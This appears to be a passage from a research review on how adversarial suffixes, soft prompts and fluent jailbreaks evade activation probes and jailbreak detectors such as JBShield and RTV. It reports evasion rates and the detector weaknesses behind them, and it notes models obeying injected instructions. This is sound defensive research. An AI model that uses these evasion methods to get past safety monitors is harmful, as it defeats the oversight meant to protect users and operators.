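Real-token attacks are closer to what an outsider could do than embedding attacks are. Three papers report adaptive attacks of this kind on detectors that read activations. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a probe for prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) attacked a harmfulness probe in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked the jailbreak detector JBShield and their proposed replacement for it, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV).

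| Detector and model | What it reads | Attacker's access | Threshold | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' probe, Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection | Model and probe, with gradients | 5% false positives | Recall fell from 100% to 47.5% |
| Bosco and Srinivasan's mean-pooled probe, Falcon-Mamba-7B | Harmfulness | Model and probe, but the search used only scores | Probability of one half | Recall fell from 100% to 0% |
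| The same probe and suffix | Harmfulness | As above | 1% false positives | Recall was 100% |
| Bosco and Srinivasan's harm-weighted probe, Falcon-Mamba-7B | Harmfulness | As above | 1% false positives | Recall was 100% |
| JBShield, Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness and signs of a jailbreak | Model and detector, with gradients | Two thresholds fitted to calibration prompts | Joint success averaged 46.2% |
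| RTV, Llama-3-8B | Refusal signals | Model and detector, with gradients | 5% false positives | Joint success reached 7% |

Only the Falcon-Mamba rows report tests of harmfulness probes. JBShield computes a harmfulness score, but it flags a prompt only if a separate jailbreak score is also high.

### A single-layer probe for prompt injection

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to find where in a model the decision to obey an injected instruction takes effect. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service agent and sent it messages telling it to abandon that role. When the model obeyed, they reran it and replaced the activation at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This reversed the outcome about nine times in ten at layer 24 of 36, but rarely in the first half of the network.

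They predicted that a detector would also work best at layer 24, and tested this by training linear probes at three layers. The benign prompts deliberately used vocabulary that resembled an injection. In the last column, the attacker disguised the injection by replacing letters with similar-looking digits.

| Layer | AUROC | Recall on disguised injections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% |
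| 36 | 0.892 | 100% |

The layer-24 probe also caught every injection under four other disguises, including synonyms and an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. An adaptive suffix cut its recall to 47.5%, so perfect recall against five fixed disguises poorly predicted its recall against an attacker who could see the probe. Wen and colleagues attacked only the layer-24 probe, so it is unclear whether the best layer for ordinary detection is also the hardest to attack.

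The same suffix barely affected a separate classifier that reads the text, whose recall fell from 62.5% to 60%. The attack wasn't aimed at that classifier, which was also much the weaker detector before the attack, with an AUROC of 0.709. Running both detectors would catch between 60% and 100% of the attacked prompts, depending on how many of their misses overlap, but it would also combine their false alarms. An attacker who knew about both could target both, which Wen and colleagues did not test.

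They state that the model still obeyed the injections but give no rate, so it is unknown how often an injection both evaded detection and was obeyed. Compliance can't be assumed, because in another of their experiments a universal suffix meant only to make the model obey lowered its compliance from 28% to 10%. They also don't give the number of prompts in the adaptive test. All the recall figures are multiples of 1/40, which would fit a test set of 40. In that case, the 95% interval for the probe's recall would run from 33% to 63%, and the text classifier's drop in recall would come from a single prompt.

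### Mean pooling, harm-weighted pooling and the threshold

Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It still processes tokens from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations on the request before it.

Bosco and Srinivasan found a universal suffix using one set of harmful prompts and tested it on another. At a probability threshold of 0.5 (a score of zero), the mean-pooled probe flagged every plain harmful prompt and none of those with the suffix. In their system, a flag triggers a change to the model's activations that makes the model refuse. Without the flag, the attack's success rate rose from 6.7% to 95%, the same as with no defense.

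This collapse depended on the threshold. The suffix lowered the median score from 7.8 to −7.7, but benign prompts scored around −24. When Bosco and Srinivasan used benign data to set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the same probe flagged every attacked prompt. In a related test, that threshold was about −18, so the suffix had moved the median score roughly 60% of the way to the threshold.

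Ordinary padding shows the same pattern. At the original threshold, adding four harmless sentences to a request cut detection to 81%, and adding eight cut it to 6%. At the 1% threshold, the probe flagged every padded prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences.

Lowering the threshold this far may make the detector flag more hard benign prompts, which the 1% figure doesn't show. Elsewhere in the paper, the detector flagged 21% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench. If that result came from the original threshold, as seems likely, a threshold of −18 would flag at least as many and perhaps far more, but Bosco and Srinivasan do not report the OR-Bench rate at that threshold.

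They also tested a pooling rule that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. If token $t$ has score $s_t$, the pooled score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\tau s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_j)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favors the highest scores. Suppose three tokens score 1.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and $\tau = 1$. Their weights are 88%, 7% and 4%, which gives a pooled score of 1.19. If an attacker appends a token that scores −6, the mean falls from −0.33 to −1.75, but the harm-weighted score falls only to 1.18.

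The harm-weighted probe's median score was 46.0 on one set of prompts and 45.7 on the other, with and without the suffix, well above the threshold of about 6. A second search aimed directly at this probe also failed, as the probe flagged every prompt. A probe using maximum pooling also flagged every prompt with the original suffix.

At equal false-positive rates, all three pooling rules had perfect recall, though mean pooling left a smaller margin. A longer search might have eliminated that margin, and Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that strongly "anti-harmful" padding could in principle push the mean below the threshold.

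They describe the harm-weighted score as unaffected by padding "by construction", which is slightly too strong. Maximum pooling has an exact lower bound, but with soft weights every added token takes some weight from the others. In the three-token example, adding 20 tokens that score zero would lower the pooled score from 1.19 to 0.24. This dilution mattered little in the experiment because the highest-scoring tokens took nearly all the weight.

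A developer who changes the pooling rule to resist suffixes should remeasure false alarms on benign prompts that contain alarming words. Harm-weighted pooling relies on a few high-scoring tokens, and He et al. blame this reliance for false alarms on harmless text, such as discussions of game strategy.

### JBShield and a multi-layer replacement

JBShield reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. It computes a harmfulness score at one layer and a jailbreak score at another, and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported that adaptive suffixes never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B.

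Derya and Sunar often got past it. In five settings of their attack, joint success ranged from 40.6% to 53.4% and averaged 46.2%. These rates exclude prompts for which the search produced no candidate suffix. Counting all 500 prompts lowers the average to about 43%.

The attack exploited JBShield's rule of flagging a prompt only when both scores are high. Every suffix produced a high jailbreak score, but hardly any produced a high harmfulness score. Flagging prompts when either score was high would have caught all of these suffixes, but it might have raised more false alarms, and an attacker could have adapted to that rule too. Refitting JBShield with 10 to 50 calibration examples of each kind did not help, and joint success against the refitted versions ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

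RTV instead measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these numbers with the typical patterns for plain harmless and plain harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that is far from both. A plain harmful request is supposed to pass, because RTV leaves the model to refuse it. An operator who wants to log or block all harmful requests would still need a harmfulness probe.

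RTV caught all 164 suffixes made for JBShield at a 5% false-positive rate, and 133 (81%) at 1%. When Derya and Sunar adapted the attack to RTV, the better of two versions succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts (95% interval 3% to 14%). That version took 13 times as many search steps per prompt as the JBShield attack. They use this ratio to compare computation, but they counted steps rather than computing time.

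This is probably because RTV checks for an unusual pattern, not just a high score. An attacker can evade an ordinary probe just by lowering its score, and may do so by suppressing the same internal signal that makes the model refuse. But suppressing that signal can itself make the prompt look abnormal to RTV. Derya and Sunar's results fit this explanation, since the attack overcame the model's refusal on about 95% of prompts and nearly all the failures came from RTV flagging the prompt.

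The 7% comes from RTV's own developers, just as the 0% for JBShield came from JBShield's. Derya and Sunar's other attack designs against JBShield had joint success rates between 0% and 50%, so an adaptive attack's design can matter as much as the detector. Most of their searches against RTV ran nearly to the limit without success, but token searches often get stuck even when a solution exists. Derya and Sunar also tested only one model and only real tokens. They note that embedding attacks have defeated similar outlier detectors that read raw activations, and leave open whether RTV would resist such attacks any better.

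### A withdrawn result for a reply probe

All the detectors in the table read the prompt. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* instead tested a linear probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply. It used prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The paper reported that the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 65% of the variants designed to evade it.

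That figure should no longer be used, because the author added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The note covers every measurement in the paper, including the finding that suffixes from Mistral-7B never worked on Gemma.

The note doesn't refute the paper's theoretical argument that a defense which checks whether activations at one layer look benign will miss any attack that makes them look benign there. The argument is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show whether real text can produce such activations while also getting a harmful answer, which an adaptive test has to measure.

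### Why the results differ so much

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. Wen and colleagues' 47.5% is the share of attacked prompts that their injection probe caught, while the 46.2% for JBShield is the share of attempts that produced harmful output and avoided detection. A higher figure therefore means a better defense in the first case and a more successful attack in the second. Since the injection probe missed 52.5% of the prompts, joint success against it could have been anywhere from zero to 52.5%.

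The attacks also differed in how many requests each suffix had to work on. Derya and Sunar searched for a new suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one that works on many. Bosco and Srinivasan used universal suffixes, as did Wen and colleagues, so both groups' detectors might have done worse against suffixes made for a single request.

The results also depend on the model. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a second kind of adaptive attack, searching for suffixes while their defense was running. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts and the attack succeeded once. On Mistral-7B, a similar attack lowered the detector's scores and succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for suffixes made without the defense. Without a defense, ordinary suffixes succeeded on 0% of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, so almost any detector would have looked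 strong on those two models.

The judge changed the Mistral result even more. These are the success rates with the defense running, for one set of 100 suffixes of each kind:

| Judge | Suffixes made without the defense | Suffixes made with the defense running |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 18% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma | 5% | 12% |

Adapting the attack helped, according to both judges. But by Llama Guard's figures, the defense appeared to have stopped working, since this attack succeeded on only 42% of prompts with no defense. Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma more here because they think Llama Guard reacted to the cooperative opening that the suffixes were built to produce.

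The effect of which tokens a detector reads is harder to isolate. JBShield reads only the last token, which a suffix can directly influence. A probe that takes the maximum over all tokens keeps whatever score the request itself had. This fits the failure of JBShield and the success of maximum pooling on Falcon-Mamba, but RTV resisted fairly well despite reading only the last five positions. No test changed the reading position while keeping the model, attack and threshold fixed.

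Probes that read different positions may detect different signals. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared harm directions found at the last token with those found by maximum pooling at the same layer. The two were nearly at right angles, and removing one left the other almost intact. An attack that suppresses one signal might therefore leave the other readable, which would be a reason to monitor both. The paper did not test adversarial inputs, so this remains a hypothesis.

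### What text filters look for

A text filter can catch the gibberish from an unrestricted token search without reading any activations. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising. If the model gives each token $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$ based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i)\right).$$

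A request whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If the request has 20 tokens and an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in 50,000 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to 1,000, which a filter could easily flag. If the request has 180 tokens, the same suffix raises the perplexity only to about 44. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short part of it, as it does in a mean-pooled probe. Scoring short stretches of text separately helps in both cases.

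A perplexity filter can't be expected to stop harmful text that reads naturally. Bosco and Srinivasan tested one on Falcon-Mamba against three kinds of hand-written jailbreak: telling the model how to begin its answer, asking it to play a character, and presenting the request as fiction. They also tested SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results.

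| Defense | Prescribed opening | Role-play | Fiction | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81.5% | 87% | 12% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% | 81.5% | 87% | 19% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 72% | 86.5% | 29% |

The filter stopped none of the attacks and made the system refuse more safe prompts. It helps only by forcing attackers to write fluent text, so the protection it gives depends on how much harder that makes the attack.

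### What fluency costs an attacker

A fluency constraint greatly reduces the number of suffixes to choose from. At a perplexity of 20, each position offers roughly 20 plausible tokens, or about 4.3 bits of choice. A fluent 16-token suffix therefore has about 69 bits of choice, compared with 272 for an unrestricted suffix of the same length on Llama-3.1-8B. A fluent suffix would need about 63 tokens to match that.

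Services accept long prompts, so an attacker may be able to make up the difference with length. But extra length doesn't guarantee an equally effective attack, because some choices are more useful than others.

The cleanest way to measure how much a fluency constraint hinders an automated search is to run the same search with and without it. Cardoso and colleagues' feature searches and Akar's attempts to overcome refusals both suggest that the constraint does hinder the search, but neither gives a figure for attacks on a monitored model.

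Fluent attacks don't have to come from a constrained search, however. Bosco and Srinivasan's results with no defense allow a rough comparison between hand-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes, all scored by Llama Guard:

| Model | Prescribed opening | Role-play | Fiction | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 98% | 81.5% | 87% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 63.5% | 96.5% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0% |

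The hand-written text did better than the gibberish in every case. This doesn't show that requiring fluency never weakens an attack, because people developed these jailbreaks over years of trial and error, while each GCG suffix came from one limited search. A different suffix search on Falcon-Mamba reached 97.5%. Other comparisons are mixed. Fluent text beat a gradient-guided search in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but PAIR slightly trailed GCG under the rubric that Nguyen and colleagues used. An attacker who starts from natural language may lose little or no effectiveness, even if adding a fluency penalty to a token search makes that search much worse.

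### Fluent text against probes

Most of the evidence on fluent text and probes comes from fixed attacks that were not adapted to the probe. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read only the last token of the prompt, on three models. The probes caught at least 96% of the plain harmful requests in two standard collections. The same kind of probe missed a substantial share of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, although it had caught most of those requests in their plain form. Lowering the threshold would have caught some of the missed requests but caused more false alarms, which were already common on XSTest's safe prompts.

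Signs of harm may remain elsewhere in such a prompt. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examined how individual tokens contributed to a detector's score on a role-play jailbreak. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, tokens stating the harmful request consistently raised the score, while those setting the scene raised it in some places and lowered it in others. The result comes from a single illustrative prompt, but it suggests that a probe reading every token could catch some jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses.

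Derya and Sunar compared their two detectors on standard attacks, with 50 prompts for each. AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces readable prompts, but it evolves them from existing jailbreaks.

| Attack | Text | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Mostly gibberish | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | Fluent | 77% | 58% |

Both detectors did worst on PAIR, and Derya and Sunar explain that its prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield scored higher, but it learns from 30 examples of each attack and assumes that the operator knows which attack is coming. A real operator might not have this advantage. The other detector, which best resisted adaptive gibberish, did worse than JBShield on fluent text that wasn't designed to evade it.

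A high detection rate on fluent jailbreaks can also be misleading because a probe may be responding to the jailbreak template rather than the request inside it. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this often happened with probes trained only on plain prompts. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, such probes flagged every benign prompt placed in a template. Adding benign prompts in templates to the training data eliminated these false positives, and the probes still caught every harmful prompt in a template. But at one of two places they tried reading from in Zamba2, a model that mixes attention with a state-space design, the retrained probe still flagged every benign prompt in a template.

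On RWKV-6, by contrast, wrapping harmful requests in a widely known role-play prompt cut detection from 100% to 0% without any optimization. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B and mapped onto RWKV-6's activations missed the same prompts. In a separate test on RWKV-6, a probe caught every harmful request in a jailbreak template, so detection seems to depend heavily on the wording, and testing only one template could give misleading results.

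Kramár and colleagues ran the closest thing to an adaptive test with fluent text. Their selected Gemini probe missed about 42% of reworded cyberattack requests, but the test used no gradients and covered one kind of misuse. Human testers also attacked the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but they faced a complete set of defenses, so the results can't be attributed to the probe alone.

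None of these papers compares fluent and unrestricted suffixes against the same harmfulness probe, so it is unknown how much a fluency constraint hinders an attacker facing a probe. A test could measure this by counting joint success with and without the constraint, using the same model, requests, threshold and amount of search. A probe's resistance to gibberish suffixes is a poor substitute for this test, because the most successful fluent attacks in these studies were rewritten requests and role-play prompts, not suffixes from a search constrained to readable text.

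## How far success falls from embeddings to tokens, and why

Attacks on harmfulness probes succeed less often with token suffixes than with soft prompts, but the size of the drop is uncertain. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Soft prompts could cut probe recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of attempts still produced harmful output. Token suffixes produced harmful output less often and did not fully evade probes that read the model's reply.

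### An uneven comparison

In a 2024 preprint of the same paper, Bailey and colleagues describe three differences between the two tests that affect how to interpret the drop in success.

| Difference | Soft prompts | Token suffixes | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full access to the model | Model's output scores and the probe's score, without gradients | Makes it look larger |
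| Task | One soft prompt for all requests | A new suffix for each request | Makes it look smaller |
| Sample | A held-out set of requests | 20 requests | Makes it less certain |

An experiment by Fort gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to make one input serve many requests. When the same altered embeddings had to force $n$ different continuations of $n$ different texts, the length they could dictate for each one was

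$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa a}{n},$$

where each of the $a$ altered positions can dictate $\kappa$ tokens for a single text. On Pythia-1.4B, one position could dictate about 128 tokens for one text or 16 for each of eight. The cost for a jailbreak is probably smaller, because harmful requests all call for a cooperative answer, whereas Fort's continuations had nothing in common. Still, Bailey and colleagues also tried universal token suffixes and found none that worked. With the same task for both attacks, the gap might have been larger than the one they measured.

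The small sample adds a lot of uncertainty. If token suffixes had produced harmful output for 16 of 20 requests, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 58% to 92%, which includes the 90% rate for soft prompts.

### Three possible explanations

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, says text is harder to attack than images because tokens leave the attacker fewer inputs to choose from and make the search harder. The uneven comparison is a third possible reason for the drop that Bailey and colleagues found.

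| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Token searches miss suffixes that would work | Better algorithms or more computation will close most of the gap |
| Few suffixes both draw out a harmful answer and evade the probe | Token success will level off below soft-prompt success, however good the search |
| The two tests were unequal | The gap will change when access, task and requests are the same |

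All three could be partly right. For a given suffix length, the success rate of a token attack is

$$S = E \times F,$$

where $E$ is the share of requests for which a working suffix exists and $F$ is the share of those for which the search finds one. A success rate of 30% could mean that suffixes exist for every request and the search finds 30% of them, or that they exist for only 30% and the search finds them all.

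There is good evidence that token searches can miss most of the available solutions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two pre-GCG searches on problems known to have solutions. The researchers had already used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely word. The better search solved 11.1% of the problems and the other 3.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised the better result only to 30.6%.

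The same two searches made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases, while altered images succeeded every time on two models built on Vicuna. Much of Vicuna's apparent resistance to text attacks probably came from weak searches. GCG appeared the following month, and Cakar and colleagues cite a 100% success rate for it on Vicuna-7B, although the tasks and scoring differed, so the two rates for text attacks aren't directly comparable.

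The evidence that working suffixes are scarce is less clear. In Fort's token experiment, forcing one particular output token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. This fits the idea that each extra output token adds a condition and leaves fewer solutions. But Fort's simple search may have missed shorter solutions. Longer suffixes also helped on the GPT-2 problems, where short solutions definitely existed, so an improvement with length doesn't show that there were no shorter solutions.

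A rough calculation suggests that evading a probe need not take many extra tokens. Suppose one in 1,000 of the suffixes that produce a harmful answer also evades the probe. Evasion then adds about 10 bits of constraint, since $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$. At Fort's measured rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, this would take 83 input bits, or about five tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from a tiny model and the one-in-1,000 share is invented. The share could be far smaller, or even zero, if producing a harmful answer conflicts with evading the probe.

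Evading the probe and producing a harmful reply are more likely to conflict when the probe reads the reply, because the reply has to contain the harmful material. Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors made a model worse at writing database code, so even an attacker who can use vectors may have to give up some quality. This conflict might also explain why token suffixes did not fully prevent detection by the probes that read replies.

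Unequal testing surely affects the measured gap but probably doesn't account for all of it. Dubey and colleagues tested both attacks on the same requests with the same number of runs, and soft prompts still had the higher average success rate. Adding a probe to those tests could have widened the gap.

### Better searches and larger models

If weak searches explain most of the gap, token attacks should improve as search algorithms do. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) spread GCG's search over several short runs and continued only the most promising ones. On 200 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and reduced the running time.

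The new result also implies that working suffixes existed for at least 78.7% of the requests, barring errors by the automated judge. Ordinary GCG therefore found them for at most 56% (43.7/78.7) of the requests that had them. The gain did not carry over to every model. When Xiao and colleagues tried the suffixes on Gemma-7B, the improved ones succeeded on only 7.2% of requests, compared with 5.8% for the originals.

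AI agents can now improve the search algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 existing methods and asked them to write better ones, then compared the old and new methods using the same amount of computation for each.

| Target | Test | Best existing method | Best method written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe | 40 harmful requests | 47.5% | 80% |
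| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 50 harmless instructions | 82% | 100% |

A second, independent run on the safety classifier reached 75%, so the improvement wasn't due to chance. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. The methods used on Meta-SecAlign had been developed on other models with a different task, which suggests that they are better search methods in general. Neither target was an activation probe, and the Meta-SecAlign test only required the model to output one harmless word.

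In at least one model family, larger models have resisted token search better. Cakar and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with the same number of search steps for every size, and Soft-GCG's success fell to zero at 12 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, in addition to the possible effects of safety training and vocabulary size.

An attack's failure within a fixed budget doesn't show that a larger model would resist a longer search. Cakar and colleagues chose not to run longer attacks on larger models, partly for safety reasons. In *Claudini*, attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign had ten times the computing budget of those on the 8-billion-parameter version, roughly in proportion to model size, and the best method succeeded every time.

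Model size may affect embedding and token attacks differently. In Fort's tests, altering one embedding could control 24 output tokens on a model with 70 million parameters and 105 on one with 2.8 billion, because larger models have longer embeddings. If token attacks become harder with size while embedding attacks do not, the gap in success will be wider on large models than on the small ones researchers usually test. This is only a guess, because Fort's models had no refusal training.

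### How to separate the explanations

A controlled comparison of soft prompts and token suffixes would use one model, one probe, one set of requests and a threshold fixed on benign data. The prompts and suffixes would have the same length and position, and both attackers would have the same access. The testers would run each attack both with a separate input for each request and with one input for all requests, and measure joint success at several computing budgets. If the true joint success rates were 90% and 70%, they would need about 60 requests per attack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

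If the gap between embedding and token success nearly disappeared under equal conditions, unequal testing would explain most of the original difference. If the gap remained but token success kept rising with more computation, weak search would be the better explanation. A plateau in token success would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that no more working suffixes exist or that the search is stuck.

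The testers could estimate $F$ by running the token search on problems with known answers. They could use brute force to find short texts that produce a rare but harmless output without triggering a probe for some harmless topic, then check how often the search finds a solution. Suppose token attacks succeed on 20% of the real requests. If the search solves 25% of the known problems, working suffixes probably exist for about $0.20 / 0.25 = 80\%$ of requests. If it solves 95%, they probably exist for only about 21%, and the scarcity of working suffixes is the main limit.

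The estimate depends on the known problems being as hard as the real ones. Brute force can find only fairly common solutions, so the test might overstate how well a search works. Testers could partly check this by seeing whether $F$ falls as the known solutions become rarer.

### What the overlap between tokens and embeddings proves

Every token suffix has an equivalent soft prompt, made from the same rows of the embedding table. Not every soft prompt has an equivalent token suffix, so results for one kind of attack apply to the other only in some cases.

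| Result | What follows at the same length and position |
|---|---|
| A proof that no soft prompt succeeds | No token suffix succeeds |
| A failed search for soft prompts | Nothing certain about either kind |
| A successful soft prompt | A successful token suffix may or may not exist |
| A failed search for token suffixes | Nothing certain about either kind |
| A successful token suffix | The equivalent soft prompt also succeeds |

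The last row gives testers a way to check their soft-prompt search. If a token suffix gets past a probe but the search finds no soft prompt that does, the search was too weak. Similarly, in one setting of Akar's harmless German experiment, suffixes worked more often than soft prompts.

The proof in the first row would have to cover vectors of any size, or at least a range that includes every token. If no two rows of the embedding table are more than a distance $D$ apart, letting each embedding move by up to $D$ covers every possible replacement of the existing tokens, but a smaller limit may miss some. *MixAT* shows why the size of the limit matters, since models trained against small changes to a request's embeddings remained vulnerable to rewording.

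A limit as large as $D$ would make the test very hard to pass, since even the specially trained models in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments failed against attacks with no limit. The overlap between tokens and embeddings could in principle give a strong guarantee, but no probe discussed here has come close to passing the test.

A successful soft prompt is also weak evidence that a text prompt would work. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that a working adversarial embedding consistently failed after being rounded to the nearest real tokens, because rounding moved it too far for the attack to keep working. But rounding tries only one nearby text, so its failure doesn't rule out a different suffix that works.

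*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a stronger result about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations partway through its computation. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions about how the model was trained, a steered activation almost surely matches none of them. Even if someone chooses the steering vector to match a real prompt at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

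They conclude that successful steering should not count as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is fair, but the proof concerns exact activations, and an attacker only needs the right behavior. Any activation that scores below a probe's threshold goes unflagged, and ordinary prompts routinely produce such activations. Akar's suffixes made models answer in German without having to reproduce the steered activations exactly. The proof therefore does not rule out text that both elicits a harmful answer and evades a probe.

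### Worst-case and realistic tests

One argument for judging probes by the worst case is that, as Che and colleagues point out, the worst behavior found with text gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Recent progress in token search supports this, since a test with ordinary GCG would have missed many suffixes that later methods found.

Che and colleagues also found that different attacks tend to exploit related weaknesses. Across their 65 models, three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked. Adding results from attacks on embeddings, activations or weights to those from text attacks modestly improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. These predictions concerned the models' answers rather than detection by probes.

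Worst-case tests can also help a developer choose between probe designs, even if every design eventually fails and none can be called secure. Bailey and colleagues report that some probe architectures were more robust than others.

The opposing view is that a probe should be tested only on inputs a real user can send. A probe on a text-only service never receives arbitrary vectors, and someone running their own copy of the model can remove the probe. A developer who rejected every probe that failed against soft prompts might give up a monitor that takes little compute and stops most actual misuse. For example, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught most of the replayed text attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A soft-prompt test would not reveal this large benefit.

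Kramár and colleagues also test their Gemini probes on text. Their long prompts and multi-turn conversations exposed failures that an embedding attack on short requests could easily miss. They cite work arguing that stopping adaptive attacks may be impossible, and suggest using probes alongside measures aimed at individual users.

Realistic tests can also miss attacks, because they cover only the kinds of text that testers think to try. *MixAT* trained one version of Zephyr-7B only on requests reworded with persuasion techniques. The success rate of that kind of attack fell from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG suffixes still worked on 55% of requests.

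Measured attack success also depends on how strong the tester is. Alfano and colleagues built an automated red-teaming agent, which looks for ways to make a model misbehave, and compared it with PAIR on 100 harmful cybersecurity goals. With up to 256 queries per goal, the agent succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 54%, so testing with PAIR alone would have made the system look much safer than it was. However, the agent could also rewind conversations and sometimes alter the results of the model's tools, which an ordinary user might not be able to do.

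For a text-only service, text attacks give the better estimate of what users can do now, while embedding attacks help show how much safety margin would remain if text attacks improved. However, Fort notes that some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and insert them into the model without converting them to tokens. Anyone who controls those vectors can mount something close to an embedding attack, so embedding tests are also realistic for these systems.
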